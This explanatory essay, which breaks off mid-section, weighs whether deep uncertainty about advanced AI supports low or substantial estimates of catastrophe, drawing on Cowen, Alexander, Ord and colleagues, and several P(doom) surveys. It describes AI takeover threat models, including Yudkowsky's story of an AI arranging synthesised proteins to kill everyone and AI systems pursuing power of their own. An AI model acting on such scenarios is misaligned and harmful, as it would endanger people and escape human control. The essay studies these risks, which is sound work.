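# Whether radical uncertainty about AI justifies low or substantial estimates of catastrophe

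## What it means to be radically uncertain about AI

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control of the future. Others think this is nearly impossible. No such event has happened, and the systems that people fear most would be unlike any earlier technology. The dispute is therefore partly about AI and partly about what a person may reasonably believe when nobody can foresee the outcome.

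Suppose two colleagues, Nora and Felix, agree that nobody can foresee what AI systems far more capable than people will do. Nora concludes that there is no point in worrying, since every disaster story is a guess. Felix thinks there is strong reason to worry, because companies are building something whose behaviour they cannot predict. Since they disagree only about what follows from this uncertainty, neither can settle the argument by producing a fact about AI.

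Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, describes a common reply to high estimates of AI catastrophe: people are bad at predicting new technology, so a high number must be overconfident. Langosco witnessed one discussion in which the two sides' estimates were 0.5% and about 10%, and another in which they were 10% and 90%. The 10% estimate was the higher one in the first discussion and the lower one in the second, which suggests that the appeal to ignorance does not determine a probability without some further assumption.

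### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who proposed the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). One of Knight's examples is a champagne maker who loses some bottles every year because they burst. The maker cannot say which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can treat the loss as a fixed cost like wages. Fire insurance, which Knight also used as an example, does the same for buildings. Some uncertainty about AI is measurable in this way too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent 3,330 requests to language models (the systems behind chatbots) and asked for replies in a fixed format, and 96.7% of the requests returned valid replies. Anyone repeating the exercise with the same models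 could expect about one failure in thirty.

Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for what nobody can measure. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to work out the chance of a mistake. Knight thought business people still estimate how likely their own judgment is to be right, and act on the estimate. But he thought it seriously misleading to treat that estimate like the champagne maker's percentage of bottles that burst.

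Later writers shifted the emphasis from measuring probabilities to listing possible events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on applying insurers' methods to AI, describes Knightian uncertainty as a state in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. The term has that meaning here. For example, a biological attack planned with an AI system's help is a known possibility, but there is little evidence on how likely it is. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams playing the attackers got little appreciable benefit from a language model. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found another way to use the model.

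Radical uncertainty goes further than Knightian uncertainty because not even the possible outcomes can all be listed. The phrase comes from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whose book *Radical Uncertainty* appeared in 2020. They use it more broadly, to cover vagueness, ambiguity and badly defined problems as well. They call Covid-19 a classic case, because people knew that pandemics were likely but could not have put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Under the narrower definition, this example is closer to Knightian uncertainty, since another pandemic was a known possibility.

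The printing press fits the narrow definition better. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that the press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's workshop could have foreseen all of these effects. The equivalent for AI is a harm that no one has thought of yet, so no one can give an example. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those not yet imagined. They propose that teams of scenario writers keep moving events out of the last group.

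AI catastrophe does not fit neatly into this scheme. Two outcomes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", cover every possibility, but nobody can list all the ways in which either might come about. One of the main things the two sides disagree about is whether belief should be guided by the complete list of outcomes or the endless list of ways to reach them.

### Credence, priors and odds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It depends on what that person knows. Knight imagines an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that both colours are present, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The probability of drawing red is 0.5 for the first man and 0.75 for the second, though the urn is the same. A credence in an AI catastrophe is informally called P(doom), for "probability of doom".

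A prior is the credence someone holds in a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. The effect of evidence is easiest to see in odds, where a credence of 0.75 is 3 to 1 in favour. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

> new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

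Suppose two urns look alike, but one holds three red balls for every black one and the other holds three black for every red. A player faces one of them and has no idea which, so her odds that it is the mostly red urn are 1 to 1. She draws a red ball. A red ball is three times as likely to come from the mostly red urn (3/4) as from the other (1/4), so her odds rise to 3 to 1. She puts the ball back and draws red again, which raises her odds to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. Another player watches the same two draws but started at a credence of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, because he had heard that the host nearly always brings out the mostly black urn. The two red balls raise his odds to 9 to 99, a credence of about 0.08.

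Both players reasoned correctly from the same evidence. If the lights had gone out before either of them saw a ball, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and each would have kept their initial credence. Nora and Felix are close to that situation. To the extent that they really know nothing about how AI will turn out, any difference between their estimates comes from the priors they started with.

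### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Extinction alone would be too narrow a definition because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), people who study such risks care just as much about outcomes that leave survivors, such as a totalitarian regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves also calls the word "permanent" awkward, because somebody living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it would last.

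Greaves would classify an event as a catastrophe according to how bad it is, with premature extinction as the benchmark. The definition used here depends only on what happens, so it has the drawback of including a takeover by an AI that treats people well. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider such a takeover the best available future, and they count as doom only the cases in which the AI's goals are wrong from the beginning or go wrong later and stay wrong. Langosco's P(doom) covers any takeover by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual work).

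These definitions can give very different probabilities of doom for the same scenario. In one of Growiec and Prettner's invented scenarios, AI able to do all economically valuable work is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over. If it takes over, it has a 10% chance of having the wrong goals and, if its goals are right at first, a 10% chance of being unable to correct them later. The probability of doom is about 15% by their definition and at least 80% by Langosco's.

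An estimate also depends on its conditions and deadline. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if superhuman AI arrives, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2100, and no danger otherwise could truthfully report either 10% or 5%. The figures below come from Kauk, Growiec and Prettner, a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), and a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

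| Who answered | Event | Condition or deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | The same | If AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (*An International Agreement*) | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | If AI outperforms people at all tasks | 38% of them said at least 10% |
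| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (*An International Agreement*) | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None | 10–25% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, 2026 (Growiec and Prettner) | Extinction or near-extinction through AI | By 2100 | About 3% |

Kestin and Soares give several reasons not to read the tenfold gap between the top two rows as a disagreement over one question. Their audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the "unimpeded" clause may have pushed answers up, the audience picked from seven ranges whereas the researchers typed a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

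### The spread, and three questions behind it

Even people who answer the same question give very different estimates. Kauk reports that among 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Estimates from named individuals vary even more. Growiec and Prettner list the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%.

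Lists of named estimates can be unreliable. The same list puts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts him at 10–20%. But misquotation cannot plausibly account for the whole gap between LeCun and Yudkowsky.

Some of that gap comes from different pictures of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Those who knew least about AI safety research tended to worry least. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the correlations are modest, so these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They also don't help decide between Nora and Felix, since each claims to reach a conclusion without any firm picture of AI.

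Their quarrel runs together three questions. What credence does ignorance support? Does it support any credence? And what should people do in the meantime?

Judging how likely AI catastrophe is does not settle what to do about it. Cowen calls it a distant possibility and wants development to go ahead, yet he also supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and has funded some of it. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict how likely doom is, but still conclude that even a low probability would justify heavy spending on safety. Writers also disagree about whether acting requires a probability estimate. Knight concedes that a man who knows only that an urn contains balls of two colours would, if he had to bet, have to treat the chances as equal. King and Kay agree that people must decide without knowing the future, but think it is a mistake to assume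 that they attach probabilities to everything that might happen.

There are four positions on these questions. Cowen holds that when nobody can foresee the future, every specific scenario is unlikely, including AI catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), replies that ignorance doesn't justify a confidently low estimate, and that anyone who wants one has to argue for it. Langosco maintains that ignorance is a reason for pessimism if advanced AI is a default-failure case, meaning an undertaking that goes wrong unless people get specific things right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that no known method produces a probability of AI catastrophe reliable enough for governments to act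 on.

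## The argument that an unknowable future makes catastrophe a distant possibility

Tyler Cowen published the best-known version of this argument on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. He thinks most living Americans grew up in an unusual period, physically safe and free of radical technological change, and that AI is about to end it. He argues that few people are ready to think about what comes next because they grew up this way. He calls nearly all the reactions he sees "copes", including the optimists'.

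### The steps of the argument

Cowen argues from history that people can predict the short-term effects of technologies such as fire, printing and fossil fuels, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting the medium or long term. He says people at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw its effects no better than Gutenberg's contemporaries foresaw those of printing. In the case of fire, he imagines someone objecting that everything will burn, and remarks that on balance it was good that people went ahead.

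Cowen concludes from this that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". In his view, AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, but so is every other future that anyone might imagine, and nobody should be impressed that it is on a par with them. He therefore declines to rebut the pessimists point by point, since that would mean accepting that people can work out the answer by arguing.

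Cowen also has an explanation for why intelligent people argue themselves into fear. Destruction is easier than creation, and it is also easier to describe. Someone describing a future in which society holds together has to explain how laws, markets and habits adjust to one another, often in ways that nobody planned. Cowen therefore expects people who reason about the future from a blank slate to grow more pessimistic the longer they do it.

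Cowen expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that the calm period is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option. He argues that if people must face radical uncertainty whatever they do, they should at least get something in return, such as cheap intelligence, help against other threats to human survival, and a longer spell of American leadership.

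The essay makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first, about probability, is that a high credence in catastrophe is a mistake because every specific future is unlikely and catastrophe is a specific future. Only this claim, if true, would make catastrophe unlikely. The second, about bias, is that a persuasive argument for doom is weak evidence that doom is coming, because such arguments are easy to produce. The third, about choice, is that the uncertainty of a future with AI is not enough to make a future without it preferable, because standing still is impossible.

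### Many unlikely scenarios can add up

Plenty of evidence supports the premise that people predict the future badly. When a piece of science fiction about AI shook the stock market in February 2026, Thompson (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, took it as a clear sign that absolutely no one knows how even the next few years will go. *Thinking about Life with AI*, a reply to Cowen on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, recalls a 1950 magazine article about life in the year 2000 that anticipated video calls in some form but still assumed "the housewife of 2000" would do the shopping and cleaning. The reply also points out that calling AI as unpredictable as fire or printing is itself a bold prediction.

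If nobody can foresee the details, it is also reasonable to conclude that each detailed story is unlikely. In 2022, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that sends back proteins, and bribes or persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds the machinery that kills everyone. If this story has five steps, and each has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a probability of about 3%, and every added detail lowers it further.

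Catastrophe, however, is not a detailed story. It is the whole group of futures that end in extinction or permanent loss of human control. Suppose there are 200 ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each has a probability of 0.1%, and no two of them can both happen. The probabilities then add:

> 200 × 0.1% = 20%

If the 200 ways are independent, so that more than one could happen, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A sceptic could therefore be right that each one has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the overall risk would still be slightly more than one in six.

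How unlikely a scenario looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. Listing a hundred viruses separately turns an engineered pandemic into a hundred improbable scenarios without changing the overall danger. Good futures can be divided in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. If 2 of them are catastrophes, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2%; if 200 are, it is 20%; and if 900 are, it is 90%. In all three cases, Cowen could truthfully say that every specific future is unlikely. That observation is therefore consistent with any probability of catastrophe, and to reach a low one he would also have to show that catastrophic futures make up a small share of the total.

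Cowen could answer that he never meant his agnosticism to yield a probability. That would be consistent, but he would also have to stop calling catastrophe a "distant" possibility, since that is a rough estimate of its probability.

His example of fire raises a further difficulty, because people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing its particulars. Anyone in the Stone Age who had watched a hut burn down could have predicted that fire would destroy more homes, though not the Great Fire of London.

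The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. In early 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots. He argued that the language models of the time posed no such threat because they could only talk to people. Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he was "a lot more worried". He had failed to see that a system trained on language could also write computer code with little human help. He had also left out starvation. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software. Smith expects AI to write all of that software before long, and if it stopped working, there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. E. M. Forster used much the same plot in a 1909 short story.

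Smith gives no probability for this and does not rank it first among his fears, because he expects people could call in a rival AI to fix the machines. His greatest worry, engineered viruses, was on the 2023 list. But his experience is a problem for anyone who finds unpredictability reassuring. He had gone through the known dangers as a careful sceptic would and found each one remote, and he was caught out by a capability he had not foreseen.

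### How much an argument for doom is worth

The claim about bias is more plausible. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) says the demand for technological apocalypses seems much greater than the supply, and looks for a common pattern in how such fears spread. It concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the trend.

Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, written before he became more worried, argues that one can claim almost anything might cause an unforeseen disaster. He accepts that the effects of a superintelligent AI are hard to foresee, and likens people who ask what it would do to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills. But other developments raise similar fears in his account. Social media might make societies collapse, video games might absorb people so much that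 they stop having children, and universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to die out slowly in comfort.

If Cowen and Smith are right, the odds formula implies that hearing a persuasive story of doom should barely change a person's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose that someone would come up with such a story for 95% of the technologies that will cause a catastrophe and for 90% of those that won't. Hearing one about AI would then multiply the estimated odds of catastrophe by 95/90, or about 1.06. An estimate of 1% would rise to just above 1%, and an estimate of 50% to about 51%.

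So the claim about bias, even in a strong form, is only a reason for people to return to the credence they had before they heard the argument. Cowen writes as though that credence were low. He may be right, but the ease of inventing disasters does not show that it should be.

Smith's list also mixes very different cases. It includes video games, but also nuclear weapons, which he agrees might kill everyone. Someone can tell a frightening story about either, so judging how dangerous each one is requires looking at what it can do. People who worry about AI usually point to something specific about it, for instance that it might pursue goals of its own. Judging whether they are right requires looking at AI itself, and false alarms about other inventions can at most shift the starting odds.

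Some evidence on bias is hard to interpret. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about safety research tended to worry least. This could be because long exposure to arguments about AI risk makes people gloomy, or because the danger is real and people who study it find out about it.

Cowen says that destruction is easier to describe because it is easier to do. If he is right, the pessimists' stories are short partly because few things have to go wrong, which would be a reason to take them more seriously.

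Arguments for safety can suffer from similar faults. "People feared fire too" is nearly as short as "boom", and a listener can accept it without learning anything about AI. Smith's 2023 post shows another fault, since anyone who tries to rebut every danger will rebut only those that come to mind. The benefits of AI are also easy to picture. In a podcast interview, The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (2026), Cowen told his hosts that they, or certainly their children, would live to 98 and die of old age. A listener who discounts vivid stories of doom should discount this one too, and Cowen's remark about "copes" suggests that he would have to agree. It is hard to say whether the two biases are equally strong, since nobody has measured either.

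### The case from Hume

A more careful version of the distrust of long arguments draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what only through experience. Nobody has experience of AI systems far more capable than people. On this view, chains of reasoning about what such systems would do deserve little confidence, and researchers will learn more by testing the systems that exist. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together" in practical affairs, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

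This is a good argument for experiments and for wide margins of error. It applies equally to optimists, since nobody has experience of vastly superhuman systems behaving well either. Early experience with weaker systems may also be misleading if they differ from stronger ones in ways that matter, and only further reasoning could show whether they do.

Waiting for evidence also doesn't justify a credence near zero in the meantime. Suppose a follower of Hume thinks there is a one in ten chance that the next decade's experiments will justify a 30% credence in catastrophe. Her credence today should then be at least 3%, because it should equal the average of the credences she expects the evidence to justify, weighted by their chances (0.1 × 30% = 3%, plus whatever the other outcomes contribute). To go much lower, she would already have to be confident about how the experiments will turn out.

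### The claim that nobody can stand still

Many readers took the claim about choice to be the main point of Cowen's essay. When the online newspaper The Free Press reprinted the essay in 2023, its editor introduced it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped".

Cowen is right that a world without advanced AI would also be uncertain. Wars and pandemics would still happen, and AI might help prevent some of them. But two uncertain futures need not be equally dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 2% chance of destroying itself this century without advanced AI, a 3% chance if it develops AI slowly, and a 6% chance if it does so quickly. None of these options is safe, but the choice still matters a good deal. Likewise, the passenger in Cowen's example may have to fly eventually, but can ask for an inspection before boarding.

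To argue for speed, Cowen has to compare it with the alternatives, and he does this by making predictions. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down. These judgments may be sensible, but they are forecasts about the medium-term effects of a radical technology, the kind of forecast he thinks no one is good at making.

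Cowen's comparison with printing is also a weak guide to action because it relies on hindsight. He writes that anyone redoing world history would choose the printing press without hesitation, even if it helped bring on the Wars of Religion, but he is judging it more than five centuries later. Smith's version, in which fearful hunter-gatherers never take up farming, relies on hindsight too. Someone in Gutenberg's time who promised that printing would lead to no great bloodshed would have been as badly wrong as someone who thought it would ruin civilisation.

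The mathematician Timothy Gowers is similarly uncertain but draws a different practical conclusion. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined its advisory panel because he does not know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

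The calculation works whether the overall risk is 1% or 50%, so it appeals to people who cannot choose between those estimates. But it requires an estimate of how much the mathematicians would help, which may be just as hard to make. Cowen and Gowers disagree less on this point than they seem to, since Cowen has funded alignment research himself. They disagree more about the value of reasoning through the question. Gowers took his uncertainty as a reason to start doing so, whereas Cowen warns that this is how people deceive themselves.

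### Cowen's view in 2025 and 2026

Cowen has kept to the claim about choice. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he argued that the American government may be tempted to slow AI down but that the country's enemies will not. That summer, also in The Free Press, he described a friend asking what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance, and his answer was "Not much." If he is right, campaigning for a halt is probably futile, but being unstoppable would not make AI any safer.

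Cowen's agnosticism about the future, however, has given way to fairly definite predictions. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that the least productive parts of an economy tend to become a larger share of it over time, and that much of the American economy, including government and the sectors it subsidises, will be slow to use AI well. In the February 2026 interview with The Long Game, he predicted that AI would not change the world very much within five years but would change it radically within ten to fifteen. He put the chance of China turning away from AI at 10%, and rejected the idea that AI will ever improve itself very quickly without human direction. In May, according to Fortune (2026), he told a conference that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs.

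The five-year forecast fits the 2023 essay, which allowed for short-term prediction. The others are harder to reconcile with it, because ten to fifteen years is at least the medium term and the claim about self-improvement has no time limit.

What he says about catastrophe has changed in the same way. In 2023 he treated it as one distant possibility among many. In the February interview he said he did not think the theories that AI will kill everyone or put everyone out of work were "close to being true", though he called the wider task of rebuilding society around AI "highly uncertain". He is now unsure how well people will adapt but fairly sure that they will survive. That is a stronger position than agnosticism and needs its own evidence. He has begun to offer some in Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective (Ep. 266)* (2025), where he said that market prices and most superforecasters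 (generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy) do not support the pessimists, and that the burden of proof is on them.

Asked about loss of control in the same February interview, Cowen replied that "humans have never controlled the world". That is true in the sense that nobody directs the weather or the world economy, but people can currently shut down their machines and replace their governments, or at least try to. Permanently losing that ability would be a catastrophe as defined here, whether or not it counts as control.

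By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that they already do, and that their advice is mostly to buy. Like the optimists, they expect AI to become enormously powerful, but they also see a real chance that it causes extinction. For an investor, the expected growth matters more than the extinction risk, so both camps recommend much the same shares.

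## The reply that a very low probability needs strong support

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in the same month, March 2023, with the Astral Codex Ten post that named the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will turn out fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. Alexander says the argument has no further step connecting that premise to the conclusion.

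Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take their uncertainty as proof that the ship was harmless. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he thinks humanity will probably survive. He still objects to treating uncertainty as proof of safety, and says he would object even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened.

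The starship example refutes the inference from ignorance to safety. But the starship is frightening partly because people know that its builders can cross interstellar space and that it is coming here. A botanist who finds an unknown moss can't say what it will do either, yet nobody treats the moss as a threat. People who disagree about whether advanced AI is more like the starship or the moss can still agree that ignorance doesn't imply safety.

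Alexander says that people reasoned in the same way for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they concluded that it would not be soon. From 2017 onwards AI advanced faster than most of them expected, and by 2023 he thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, "sort of qualifies" as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people had placed decades away. The mistake is easier to see here because "not for decades" is plainly a forecast, and someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive can't rule out that it will arrive soon.

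Saying "it will be fine" is also a forecast, and Alexander asks how confident Cowen is in it. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, in which case the two men agree, or 5–10%, or 1%. Alexander suspects that Cowen likes the phrase because it avoids sounding arrogant while still implying that people needn't worry. He also considers three ways to repair Cowen's argument, based on base rates, the number of possible outcomes and the lack of proof, and rejects them all. He thinks total ignorance would give a probability of 50%, so any other number needs an argument.

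The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in an almost line-by-line reply to Cowen's essay. He agreed that prediction is hard, but argued that leaving a risk undefined does not bring it close to zero. He also expects AI more intelligent than people to turn out badly by default, a separate and much more contested claim.

People can reject the fallacy without sharing that pessimism. One forecaster who puts doom at around 1% agrees with Cowen that the future is hard to predict, and thinks it is getting harder. The forecaster is therefore reluctant to commit to any outcome, including doom, with high confidence, and does not claim to be able to describe the outcomes that make up the remaining probability. But this person had heard the same fallacy for years from climate sceptics and found it infuriating, and thinks even a 1% chance of doom calls for serious concern and action.

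### What "one in a million" commits a speaker to

Alexander had criticised very low estimates before. In 2015 a research group published an online calculator in which users estimated the chance of dangerous superintelligent AI within a century, choosing from options between 90% and 0.01%. Several people complained that the options did not go low enough. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at perhaps one in a million or less.

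Alexander argued that someone who is entitled to claim a probability of one in a million should be able to make a million equally confident statements and be wrong about once. At twenty-five statements to a page, a million predictions about the next hundred years of technology would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and the person should expect only one to be wrong. In the experiments Alexander cited, which used true-or-false questions, people who claimed this degree of certainty were wrong about 5% of the time.

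Some tiny probabilities are reasonable. Alexander accepted that a given lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because he knew roughly how many tickets there were and that only one would win. Without a model like that, a very low estimate also has to cover possibilities that the speaker has never considered. For instance, once researchers can build something as intelligent as a rat, reaching human intelligence might mostly require making it bigger. If there is a 10% chance that this is true, and a 10% chance that researchers reach the rat's level this century, then the chance of human-level AI this century is at least 1%. Someone who puts that chance at one in a million has ruled out this route almost completely, perhaps without ever considering it.

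Even a very low probability calculated from a model can be wrong. Alexander describes investment bankers who calculated that their trading strategy had a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in any one year. It missed them the following year, during the financial crisis of 2007.

The bookshelf test is much easier to pass with a moderate estimate. LeCun's figure of below 0.01% would require at least 400 pages of predictions with only one mistake, while a person who says 1% needs only four pages. Even that is harder than it sounds, since people who said they were 99% sure in the experiments were wrong about 20% of the time, but a careful person might manage it. The test also doesn't identify which predictions will fail, so it can discredit an extreme estimate without supplying a better one.

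### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists face the same difficulty when they say that an experiment will not destroy the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider started running, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It objects that an error in such an estimate is far more likely than the disaster. It also quotes another physicist, Lisa Randall, who said in a different context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the assumptions behind it are much less certain than the prediction.

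Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Doubt about whether an argument or model is itself sound goes by the name of model uncertainty. When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, they point out, it has calculated how likely the disaster is if the report's own argument is sound. To get the full probability, a reader has to add the cases in which the argument is unsound. With X for the disaster and the upright bar for "given that":

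> P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Take a sceptic whose argument puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 5%. Then:

> (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005

That is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the sceptic's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second bracket. Even if the sceptic improved the argument until it yielded one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

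A 1% chance that an argument is flawed is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Sometimes the error is in the model. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because of a reaction involving one form of lithium, which they had left out of their calculations. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An argument about machines that don't exist yet could more easily omit something important than one about a bomb.

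The 5% is much harder to defend, and the total depends on it. The table varies only the risk if the argument is flawed, keeping the sceptic's estimate at one in a million and the chance of a flaw at 1%.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

Being ignorant doesn't tell us which row to use. People who find a flaw in an argument for safety only return to the estimate they held before they heard it, and that estimate depends on their other beliefs. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" how probable catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed. They add that setting this probability below 0.15% without a substantial argument would be too bold, because with 6.5 billion lives at stake, any higher figure would make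 the experiment unacceptable on their illustrative assumptions. That may be a good rule for deciding whether to switch on a machine, but it is a lopsided guide to belief, since a figure above 0.15% would need an argument too.

In their own main example, the safety argument was unsound even though the collider was, as far as anyone can tell, safe. A safety study for an earlier American collider estimated the chance of its converting the Earth into a strange form of matter at less than 1 in 500 million per year. The study relied partly on the fact that similar collisions happen constantly in nature and that the Earth and the stars are still there. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They repaired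 the argument and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

The risk if the reassuring argument fails therefore depends on whether there is some reason to expect trouble without it. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that it would destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to bring disaster. People who worry about AI say that it could plausibly cause a catastrophe, since it might pursue goals of its own. The formula does not settle whether they are right. If they are, the risk given a flaw is far higher than the pencil's. If AI has no more plausible a route to disaster than the pencil does, the sceptic can put that risk very low, and the total will stay low as well.

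The study of black holes that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings shows how to justify a low estimate. It gives three arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. Black holes made in the LHC should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have caused visible trouble long ago. If both arguments fail, the behaviour of dead stars shows that the holes would grow too slowly to matter. A sceptic about AI catastrophe could argue in the same way. Three independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail together only once in a thousand times, and even if the risk in that event were 50%, the resulting chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 2,000. But the arguments about AI may not be independent. One surprise about how capable AI becomes might defeat "AI won't seek power", "people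 would notice if it did" and "they could switch it off" all at once.

Since the formula works on any extreme estimate, it also lowers very high ones. If LeCun's and Yudkowsky's arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 20% if they are, LeCun's estimate of 0.01% rises to about 2% and Yudkowsky's 95% falls to 87.5%. An estimate of 10% becomes 11%. The low estimate changes most in proportion, by a factor of 200, which is why Ord and colleagues recommend the method mainly for risks that somebody has declared negligible. They also apply it to their own argument. In their example, even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still become about one in ten million, because the remaining 10% would account for most of the total.

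### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

People who find catastrophe unlikely often support their view by arguing that many things would have to go wrong for it to happen. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn (2023) asked people with low estimates what they expected to happen instead. Joshua Blake replied that most arguments for doom need several hypotheses to be true at once, so doom starts out improbable, and that he had not found the arguments persuasive enough to change his mind much.

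The usual way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

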